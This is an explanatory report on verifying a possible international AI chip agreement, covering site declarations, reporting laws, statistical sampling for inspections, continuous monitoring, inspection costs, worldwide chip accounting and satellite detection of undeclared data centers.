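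An agreement would also have to specify which types of chip it covers. The most powerful gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, so an agreement might have to cover them or make manufacturers limit their use for AI. Exempting weaker hardware would make the agreement much easier to carry out but leave a good deal of AI work outside it, at least at first.

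MIRI's draft would reduce the number of sites. Owners of small groups of chips would move them into larger data centers and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the chips were still in too many places to monitor, the agency could require the state to combine them further. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared group from an international airport within 12 hours. In the United States, the government could take the chips under its power to seize private property for public use, provided it paid the owners.

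This would keep the final register short, but governments would still have to find all the small groups within 120 days. Scher and colleagues suggest a slower alternative, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents must be declared and under monitoring within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. Intelligence services would have more time to improve their methods before the hardest part of the search, but so would anyone planning a secret data center. The slower version seems more realistic because the large sites are the easiest to find and the most useful for training, as long as chip sales and transfers are controlled from the first day.

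### What operators already report

The United States briefly had a rule that resembled these proposals. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not the number or model of its chips.

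The order's interim threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in a single data center with network connections above 100 gigabits per second. It did not specify the precision of the operations, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit operations or about 100,000 using 16-bit operations. The operator in the example would have had to report one site under the 8-bit reading and none under the 16-bit reading, and the converted factory would have been legal under both.

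In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The order therefore imposes no reporting duty in late 2026.

The European Union has a broader reporting law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, but its purpose is to save energy. Under the directive and a 2024 regulation, data center operators must report to a European database each year if a site's computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 390 H100s. This requirement is still in force in late 2026. Operators report the site's name, location, owner and operator, along with its floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat, network traffic and a general measure of server capacity. They do not have to report the number of AI chips.

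The EU database would still help regulators check whether a chip declaration was complete. The converted factory would need tens of megawatts, so if it were in Europe, its operator would have to report its energy use even though no law requires a chip count. A regulator with access to both the energy reports and the chip declarations could look for data centers with large power supplies that had declared no chips. Many would be ordinary data centers, and an operator willing to hide chips might not file an energy report either. But that operator would have to break two laws and explain its electricity use to a power company.

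The directive makes a large exception for data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. A state that wanted to hide chips could put them in one of these, and leaving that data center out of the database would be legal.

A bill in the US Senate, S.5054, uses a threshold of 25 megawatts. It imposes no duties unless it becomes law, and it will lapse if that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. As chips become more energy-efficient, more computing power fits under a fixed power threshold. Twenty-five megawatts can run nearly 20,000 H100s, not counting cooling, or enough B200s to equal about 32,000 H100s. The converted factory would need 38 megawatts if it were full of H100s, but only about 24 if it used B200s. It might then fall just below the threshold, depending on whether the law counted cooling.

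A fixed power threshold allows more undeclared computing capacity with every generation of chips. But a power company can measure megawatts without entering the building. A law could set a threshold in each unit and require a report from any site that exceeds either one.

Some US states have also moved to restrict nondisclosure agreements for data centers. Developers often ask local officials to sign these while a project is in planning, so residents may not learn which company is behind it until late in the process. Restrictions can bring a site to public attention before construction starts. But they do not require the company to report its chip count, and they have no effect on an operator that converts an existing building without asking local officials for anything.

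None of this amounts to a chip declaration. Governments could get closer to one without waiting for a treaty, for instance by adding chip models and quantities to an energy report that operators already file. Harack and colleagues advise states to start by tracking AI chips and chip-making equipment alone or in small groups, and to widen cooperation later if it is politically feasible.

### Would a list of sites reveal too much?

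Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A competitor could use a register of chip models, quantities and network connections to estimate how large an AI model a company could train and how quickly, and the locations could help an enemy pick targets.

In MIRI's draft, some of this vulnerability is intentional. Scher and colleagues want the chips in a few known places partly so that other countries could disable them if a state kept violating the agreement. They think this prospect would discourage violations. It could also discourage states from signing, especially if they feared that a rival might attack based on a false accusation.

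Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are conspicuous because of their size and power use, and the press has reported on many of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A declaration with a threshold of 10,000 would therefore reveal few addresses that a capable rival could not find itself, although the chip counts and network details might be new to it. With a threshold of 16, the addresses would be new as well. The lower threshold is better for catching small hidden sites, but it requires states to disclose more.

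One response is to file the declaration confidentially. The IAEA has held sensitive information about nuclear plants for decades, and Baker quotes an agency report saying that since 1970 there had been no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure and no complaint of one from a government under safeguards. The IAEA was judging its own record, which would not include leaks that nobody traced. Still, the record suggests that an international body can keep such secrets well enough for governments to continue sharing them. The EU energy database is also confidential. The public can see totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, but not figures for individual data centers.

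States have also shared the locations of far more dangerous sites. Under the START I arms reduction treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their long-range nuclear weapons sites, and kept this part of the agreement classified. If rivals with thousands of warheads could do that, states could presumably do the same for data centers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. START I let either side suspend nearly all verification in a crisis so that it could scatter its nuclear forces to protect them from attack. Each country could therefore reveal the locations of its mobile weapons in peacetime and hide them again if a crisis came. A large data center has to stay near its power supply, so its owner can't hide it again once a rival knows where it is.

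As a possible solution for armed forces and intelligence agencies, Harack and colleagues suggest research on putting the chips in containers. Inspectors would verify a containerized data center and install monitoring equipment, and the owner could then move it to a secret location. Its declaration would cover the chips but not their address. It is unclear whether this would work, since the monitoring equipment would have to report on the chips without revealing where they were. Inspectors would also lose a simple way of telling a declared data center from an undeclared one, because a suspicious building on a satellite image might hold containers they had already checked.

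As a simpler precaution, Harack and colleagues advise states not to build AI data centers next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that future inspectors would see less of it by accident. States could start doing this now, which would be much cheaper than moving the chips later.

Companies may object less on trade-secret grounds if their competitors have to file the same information. Many countries feared that IAEA inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against those of the nuclear-armed states, because the treaty did not require those states to accept inspections. The nuclear-armed states volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspection, and Baker reports that this was critical in easing the concern. An American or Chinese offer to declare its own data centers first might help in the same way, since those two countries have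 the most to reveal.

Confidential filing makes omissions harder to notice. If only an agency and a few governments can see the list, a journalist or a power company engineer who knows about a large data center can't tell whether it is missing. If the addresses were public, many more people could notice an omission, and operators could still file their chip counts and network details in confidence. This arrangement would suit large commercial sites, whose addresses are mostly known already. It would be much harder to accept for military sites, where omissions may be most likely.

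## How would inspectors check the chip count at a declared site?

Suppose an operator declares a site with 100,000 H100s and lists each chip's serial number. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the site has 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks. Inspectors would probably count the racks and examine a random sample of the chips, because opening every server to read every serial number would take weeks and interrupt much of the site's work.

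In an appendix to his 2023 study, Baker worked out how such a visit could go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar system of registers, random samples and security cameras. Such a system needs no new technology, so governments could start using it immediately if they were willing to admit foreign inspectors.

### One visit, step by step

The operator has to commit to its list of chips before it learns which ones the inspectors want to see. Otherwise it could delete any missing chips from the list and say they had left the day before. The operator could send the agency a cryptographic commitment to its current list every night, so that inspectors can later confirm that the list hasn't changed. MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking what chips compute, also relies on random samples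 from records that the operator has already committed to.

Baker would also require a site to keep each chip for a set period after it arrived, so the operator couldn't always claim that a chip had just shipped out. An operator with several sites should also freeze all its lists at the same time. Otherwise, it could move the same chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors.

The inspectors then arrive at short notice, so that the operator has little time to return chips it has moved to a secret site. A thousand H100s fill only 125 servers, which a crew with trucks could probably bring back within a day or two. In states that apply the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors can demand access to declared facilities on two hours' notice, compared with 24 hours under the older rules.

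On arrival, some inspectors go to the exits and check everything that leaves the building or a room they haven't inspected yet, because staff could otherwise wheel unlisted servers out of a room before the inspectors reached it. The other inspectors walk through the building with the floor plan, confirm what each room contains, and count the racks and servers.

Next, the inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the frozen list, and staff take them to the corresponding chips. The inspectors have to examine the chips themselves, because labels are easy to move. In March 2026 the US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over a scheme to send American AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and shipped them on, while the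 defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them. These are only allegations, but an inspector who relied on stickers would miss such a swap.

A better test is to switch the server on and have the chip sign a random number with its built-in secret key. Inspectors should disconnect the server from the network first, so that a real chip somewhere else can't produce the signature. H100s have such a key, but a capable state might extract it and copy it into another device, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could therefore also time the chip on a short calculation, which a replica or a much weaker chip would fail.

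### Missing chips and extra chips

Inspectors can detect missing chips by sampling serial numbers from the declared list and looking for those chips on site. This method can't detect extra chips, however large the sample, because their serial numbers aren't on the list. To find extra chips, inspectors have to start with the installed hardware, picking racks, servers and slots at random and checking whether the chips there are on the list.

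Inspectors need both samples even when the total is correct. Suppose the operator moves 1,000 listed chips to a secret site and fills the empty slots with 1,000 broken chips bought as scrap. The building still contains 100,000 chips, as declared. A sample from the list could show that some listed chips are gone, and a sample from the floor could turn up undeclared serial numbers.

Neither sample covers a room the inspectors don't know about. In an earlier example, an operator listed 25,000 chips at a site and kept another 10,000 there. If the extra chips stood among the others, a count would expose them, and a random sample of seven chips from the floor would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one. If they were behind a partition wall, inspectors could examine every chip in the known rooms and find nothing wrong.

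Design checks can help inspectors find a hidden room of chips. Inspectors can measure the building from outside and compare the result with the rooms they have walked through. They can also follow the power cables and cooling pipes from where they enter the building to the racks. Ten thousand H100s would need more than 300 racks and about 13 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a room hiding them would be large and need thick power cables. Baker suggests leaving cameras and perhaps microphones to detect construction inside the building, and using satellite images to detect it outside. Design checks would be less reliable for finding a few hundred chips, which might fit in a storeroom.

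### How many chips to check

The necessary sample size depends on how many missing chips the inspectors want to be able to detect. Let

- N be the number of chips on the list
- M be the number of those chips that are missing
- n be the number of chips the inspectors check
- p be the probability that they find at least one missing chip

If the inspectors draw one serial number at random, the probability that its chip is present is 1 − M/N. If they draw n numbers independently, the probability that all of those chips are present is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. This is the probability that the operator gets away with it, so it should equal 1 − p:

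(1 − M/N)ⁿ = 1 − p

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

For a site with 100,000 declared chips, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Missing chips | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 459 |
| 100 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

About 230 checks are therefore enough to detect a loss of 1 percent, but detecting a loss a tenth as large takes ten times as many. When only a small share of the chips is missing, inspectors need to check about 2.3 × N/M chips for a 90 percent chance of detection. That is about 2.3/M of the chips, whatever the size of the site. If inspectors check 0.23 percent of the chips at every site, they have a 90 percent chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips, whether the operator took them all from one site or a few hundred from each of several.

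The same formula works for samples from the floor. N is then the number of chips in the known rooms, and M is the number of those that aren't on the list.

The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which chips are drawn, that the missing chips are still missing when the inspectors come, and that the inspectors recognize every fake they examine. If they recognized only half, they would need 460 checks instead of 230. The formula also allows the same chip to be drawn twice, which wouldn't happen in a real inspection, so it gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, though this hardly matters for small samples.

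If 1,000 or more chips were missing, inspectors making 230 checks would have at least a 90 percent chance of noticing. Finding nothing in those checks doesn't mean the list is 90 percent likely to be right, though it's easy to misread the result that way.

Some mismatches will be innocent. If clerical errors affected 50 of the 100,000 entries, a sample of 230 would have about an 11 percent chance of including one. The MIRI overview points out that in checks on computing work, a cheat may pass off a real violation as a malfunction if inspectors are lenient, but inspectors can't treat every fault as a deliberate violation. For chip counts, an agreement could require a larger second sample after any mismatch. That sample would turn up many more mismatches if there had been a large theft, but probably not if there were only a few clerical errors. The destruction certificates in MIRI's draft would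 also help, because the operator could no longer explain an empty slot just by saying that the chip broke.

### Keeping the count up to date

An operator could pass an inspection, truck 30,000 chips away the next morning, use them for three months and bring them back. Inspectors therefore need a way to verify the count between visits.

Inspectors could use seals, as they do at nuclear sites, so that no one can open a rack without breaking the seal or leaving marks. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Sealing every server at the example site would take 12,500 seals, about half the number the IAEA verified worldwide that year. Sealing every rack would take 3,125.

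Seals suit stored nuclear material better than working computers. A container of spent fuel can stay shut for years, but technicians have to open racks whenever something fails, and each broken seal then needs an explanation. A capable state might also forge seals, and the MIRI overview doesn't rely on them as the only protection against tampering and counterfeits. Seals also can't reveal replicas that were already in a rack when inspectors closed it, so inspectors would have to check the chips before sealing the rack.

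Seals can also preserve evidence while inspectors are shut out, but inspectors have to return to check them. In early June 2026, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that the IAEA had been unable to inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the war a year earlier. Later that month, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of a return would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The IAEA's estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dated from before the war. If a state expelled inspectors from its data centers, they would likewise have only a chip count from before the expulsion.

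Cameras can show who opened a rack and what left through the loading dock. In Baker's scheme, they would also watch rooms that are not supposed to contain chips and follow shipments between sites. But a camera in the aisle doesn't show what a technician does inside a server, so someone could remove a few chips during each repair and carry them out in a toolbox. Checking a random sample of chips at the next visit would be a better defense against such slow losses, provided enough chips were missing by then.

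Inspectors can also compare the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should use. The 12,500 servers in the example can draw up to 127.5 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the extra capacity for cooling and other equipment at 20 to 50 percent, and average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A site with only its declared chips could therefore use between about 92 and 153 megawatts. If it used 92, the operator could add nearly 67,000 undeclared H100s and stay within that range.

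Better meters would narrow this down. If they measured only the servers, the range would be about 77 to 102 megawatts, which still leaves room for some 33,000 hidden chips. To do much better, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing and how much power that work should take. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an open research problem, along with the design of suitable sensors. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise expect coarse energy measurements to detect only large violations. An operator could also run its hidden chips when the declared ones were idle, or replace missing chips with electric heaters. Power meters are still worth having, because they run all the time and could reveal a sudden change that a visit would miss. (Searching a whole power grid for unknown sites is a different task.)

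The most thorough option is to keep inspectors at the site permanently. MIRI's draft treaty provides for continuous verification at declared sites, and Scher and colleagues point to a domestic precedent in American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless government inspectors are present. Inspectors also stayed on site under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts this example and reports that, across 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

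They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop. Their data show what treaty negotiators chose, which isn't evidence that it worked better. For chips, though, the sampling formula is another reason to favor monitoring when the threshold is low. MIRI's draft applies to groups of more than 16 H100s. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting 16 missing chips out of 100,000, inspectors would have to check roughly 14,000. Continuously monitoring the doors would be simpler.

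### What would inspections cost?

Baker estimated that inspections would cost less than nuclear inspections or roughly the same, meaning less than ten times as much. The IAEA conducted 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide and assumed that far fewer had cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could then visit each one several times a year without greatly exceeding the IAEA's total.

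The IAEA's number of field verifications has barely changed, at nearly 3,000 in 2025. The number of AI sites is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. If the remaining computing power were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 195 sites in total. But Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, so the others are probably smaller. If they averaged a tenth of the size, the total would be about 1,200.

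Inspectors also have to visit each site more than once a year, because a large hidden training run could take only a few months. Four visits per site would total about 800 to 4,700 a year, which is still within Baker's margin. The comparison no longer holds if a very low threshold brings in tens of thousands of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out more generally that enforcement costs rise as the threshold falls, because more people can then break the rules.

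Individual sites have grown much faster than the number of sites. In September 2024 the largest AI data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. By November 2026 the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had about 1.1 million. If inspectors still checked 230 chips there, they could miss a loss of 11,000 H100-equivalents one time in ten. To detect a loss of 1,000 as reliably as at the smaller site, they would need about 2,560 checks.

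The number of checks worldwide would still be manageable. Baker deliberately assumed a huge stock of 2.5 billion chips, and that using 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year would be enough for a serious violation. Inspectors would then have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Koopmanschap and Barten put the actual stock at 20.2 million. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could do slightly more than Grok 4's training computation in a year, so Baker's lower figure is still reasonable for a whole violation. But an operator could combine several hiding methods, so inspectors might prefer to be able to detect as few as 1,000 chips. With four rounds a year, and samples from both the list and the floor, they would need about 370,000 checks a year. By comparison, Baker estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories, plus 25,000 seals.

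The labor required depends on how long each check takes, which nobody has measured. If two inspectors needed 15 minutes per chip, and one inspector needed a minute to count each rack, the work would take about 28,500 inspector-days a year. Travel, floor plans and guarding the exits would add more. The IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites, and NEI Magazine reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023. The chip inspectorate would therefore have to be at least twice as large as the IAEA's.

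AI inspectors might be more expensive than nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Three hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, as much as the IAEA spent on all its verification in 2022. But an inspector doesn't need to know how to train a model to find a serial number and test a chip. Hardware technicians could do most of this work, and an agency could save the expensive specialists for checking what the chips compute.

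The main burden on operators is lost computing time. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and calculated a loss of 0.006 percent of annual output, about three times his estimate for nuclear inspections. With the smaller detection limit, two samples and four visits a year, the loss would be about 0.5 percent. That is still small compared with the idle time and maintenance that already keep data centers well below full capacity.

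The estimate could be too low for a site that devotes most of its chips to a single training run, since the whole run may have to pause when one server drops out. Operators already deal with server failures, and they could swap in spares during an inspection. Inspectors could also seal the sampled servers and wait for a convenient break before opening them.

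## How many AI chips could be missing from the declarations?

Chip accounting could show that chips are missing even if every declared site passes inspection. For a single country, the sum is

U = P + I − E − W − D

where

- P is the number of chips made in the country
- I is the number imported
- E is the number exported
- W is the number worn out or destroyed
- D is the number declared
- U is the unexplained remainder

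Suppose a country makes no AI chips. It has imported 500,000, exported 60,000 and destroyed 10,000, which leaves 430,000. If it declares 400,000 and the other figures are right, 30,000 chips are missing from the declaration. For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out.

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for each plant and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". At a plant that processes powders or liquids, it is rarely zero, because every measurement has error and some material sticks to the insides of pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the remainder is larger than these errors could explain. A remainder of zero doesn't prove that nothing is missing. If customs officers in the example had recorded only 470,000 imported chips, U would be zero even with 30,000 chips in a secret data center.

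Each chip has a serial number, so the remainder for one building should be exactly zero. But nobody has a worldwide list of serial numbers. Published totals are estimates, and errors in them can look like missing chips.

### Twenty million chips, and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten did a rough version of this calculation for the whole world, using Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Owners had not declared their chips, so the two researchers used the chips that Epoch AI could trace to an owner.

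| Owner | Chips (millions) |
|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 |
| Others, including smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

About 4.5 million chips, or 22 percent, therefore have no identified owner. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million is the number of H100-equivalents sold. The distinction makes little difference to the total, because there were also roughly 20 million physical chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It matters more in the figures for individual owners, since some have much faster chips than others.

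A chip's owner can be known even when its location is not. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, spread over many sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). American companies often build data centers abroad, and Epoch AI does not break down its ownership figures by country. An owner may also rent its chips to someone else. The operator with the converted factory could easily be one of the identified companies, and then the factory's 30,000 H100-equivalents would count as traced.

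Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to particular facilities. That figure probably dates from 2025, when Epoch AI launched its data center database with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites. Epoch AI has found many more since, and its *Methodology* for the database puts the located share at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

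Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grew at the same rate, buyers had received about 37 million H100-equivalents by early September 2026. Epoch AI allows three months for installation, so this computing power would have been running by early December.

| Date | World total (million H100-equivalents) | Located | No public address |
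|---|---|---|---|
| Database launch, 2025 | About 15 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| March 2026 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 15 |
| December 2026 (projected total) | About 37 | About 17 | About 20 |

The located share roughly tripled, but the amount without a public address still grew by more than half. The last row is a rough estimate, and the confidence interval alone gives a range of about 8 million to 26 million without an address.

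Most of these chips are probably not secret. Epoch AI relies mainly on public sources, prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The owners know where their chips are, and a government could require them to report the locations.

Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself. According to its ownership data, Chinese companies had just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Applied to a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the two figures for China differ by about 900,000. They cover different periods and measure different things, so the difference isn't a count of hidden chips. But an inspector drawing up a balance for China would have to explain this difference before drawing any conclusion from a smaller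 remainder.

### Why an unexplained chip may not be hidden

Some chips are missing from data centers because nobody has installed them yet. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million. The other 4 million could have been in warehouses, on trucks or in unfinished buildings. Epoch AI usually counts a chip as sold when it reaches the manufacturer's immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else.

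Other chips have broken down or gone to scrap, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract them. The omission has little effect on the total while sales grow so fast, but it could matter for an old chip model or for a country that bought most of its chips early. The remainder also includes chips owned by ordinary small companies and some that smugglers sold in China.

A case from Southeast Asia shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap between the chips a company imported and the chips found at its sites. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged equipment at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, which is far too many for a clerical error.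 No one can tell from these figures where the chips went, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. To find out, someone would have to ask the company for delivery papers and check them.

### What a small error means

Even if 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million existing chips are accounted for, as Plan A expects, about 300,000 would not be. That is ten times as many as in the converted factory. At their rated speed, 300,000 H100s could finish a computation the size of Grok 4's in about ten days.

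The factory alone would be detectable in a worldwide balance only if the error were below 0.15 percent. Current estimates are far less precise. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by dividing its revenue by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and H200. At an average price of $30,000, that means 4.2 million chips. Lowering the assumed price to $25,000 raises the estimate by about 800,000 chips, to about 5 million.

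Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million chips of its newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The difference is 460,000 chips, or about a million H100-equivalents, since a Blackwell chip has more than twice the computing power of an H100. This gap could arise without anyone hiding chips, because Epoch AI's price for Blackwell chips may be a little too high, or it may have assigned too much of the revenue to Hopper.

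Inspectors with access to sellers' records would not have to guess at prices. They could also calculate a separate balance for each operator, much as nuclear inspectors divide a large plant into areas and calculate one for each. The 30,000 H100-equivalents in the factory are a tiny part of the world's total but 19 percent of the operator's 155,000. If sellers' records showed 155,000 delivered and the operator declared 125,000, the gap would be obvious even if the records were off by several percent. The operator could hide the gap by buying the extra chips through a shell company or from a reseller. The chips would then be missing from someone else's balance, so inspectors would have to follow each resale.

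### Chips sold before an agreement

The chips already in circulation when an agreement begins are the hardest to account for, because until then buyers had no duty to track each chip or prove that they had destroyed it. South Africa's old uranium raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Estimates for older chips are especially uncertain. Epoch AI's sales data go back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chip designers, and it considers its ownership data weaker before 2023. In the year to January 2023, Nvidia earned about $11.3 billion from AI chips and related products. Its main AI chip at the time was the A100, which cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000. If all the revenue had come from A100s, Nvidia would have sold between 750,000 and 1.1 million of them, equal in computing power to about 240,000 to 360,000 H100s. Some of these chips are still running, while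 others have new owners or have been scrapped.

This old stock would become less important if production kept growing. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the chips that existed when the agreement began would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two. But many proposals would restrict production, which would keep the old chips' share large for longer. Chips typically wear out after three to six years, by Epoch AI's estimate, but a violator might need them for only a few months.

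Several kinds of records could help inspectors work out where the old chips went:

- **Sales records** give the buyer and often the serial numbers. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so inspectors would need those companies' records as well, and then the records of any cloud company or reseller further along.
- **Shipping records** can show which country a server entered and which warehouse received it. They are most useful for finding a buyer who took delivery of far more servers than its declared buildings could hold.
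- **Maintenance records** can show that a chip was still working, and where, long after its sale. A repair request or an order for spare parts from an address with no declared chips would be a good lead.

Maintenance records would be the easiest for a careful operator to avoid, since it could give up the warranty, do its own repairs and take parts from spare servers. Sales records are harder to avoid because the seller wants to be paid and has to keep its own accounts and tax returns consistent. A state could still order companies within its borders to falsify all these records. Records held abroad would then be the most useful because they would be harder for the state to change.

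### Chips made after an agreement

New chips are much easier to track because they come from few factories. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of that memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each new chip through production, testing and packaging until it was installed in a supervised data center. Governments would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Inspectors could also compare the records of different suppliers. If memory companies had delivered enough memory for 1.1 million chips but the packaging plants reported making only 1 million, the difference would need to be explained.

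A system built around TSMC would leave out Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. China would have to open up those factories as well. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because these factories are so large and complex. A secret factory would become more realistic if weaker chips became good enough for a violation, though they expect it would still be easier to find than a data center full of its chips.

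*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together. Tracking is weakest at the initial inventory, because an operator that kept chips out of it would not have to smuggle them past the cameras later.

### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Koopmanschap and Barten use the world balance to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster. They reason that investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner. A hidden cluster could not contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so they call about a million a rough upper bound. They don't calculate how many of the 4.5 million could be traced.

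A million H100-equivalents is probably much too high an estimate of what one violator could have collected in one place. The largest known AI data center at the end of 2025 had about 470,000, so a secret site with a million would have been more than twice as large. The unexplained chips are also probably scattered among many owners, and some are in boxes or landfills.

This figure is not a safe upper bound, because chips with a known owner could be hidden too. A large company could leave one of its data centers off the list, or a government could order it to. The chips in that data center would be among the 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count as traced. A state with large technology companies would find this easier than collecting chips from smugglers, and it could use several sites instead of one. To rule this out, inspectors would need an address for every traced chip and would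 have to check a sample of them.

The total is also uncertain, and the disagreement over Blackwell sales alone amounts to about as much computing power as the whole bound. The bound also applies only to the end of 2025. If the total continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the same unexplained share would be about 2.5 million.

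## Can an undeclared data center be detected from outside?

Chip accounting might show that 30,000 chips are missing, but not which building they are in. Investigators can look for that building from outside by studying satellite images, business records and electricity use. These methods detect the largest data centers fairly well but small ones poorly, and the small ones matter more as developers learn to train a single model across many sites.

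### What satellite images show

Much of a large data center's equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI looks mainly for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize each. Cooling towers stand in blocks with large round fans on top. Backup generators look like rows of plain boxes, and a substation is usually a gray lot full of metal frames and transformers. The main building is less distinctive because many warehouses are also large, with flat and often pale roofs, though warehouses usually have trucks and loading bays around the edges. Analysts need images with pixels 50 centimeters or less across, which cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

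Construction is easier to spot than a finished site, because it takes many months and changes a lot of ground. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground in Ajman, and a free low-resolution satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Satellite images can therefore expose a false statement about a site whose location is known.

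Aerial and satellite images can help check whether a data center complies with its permits. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

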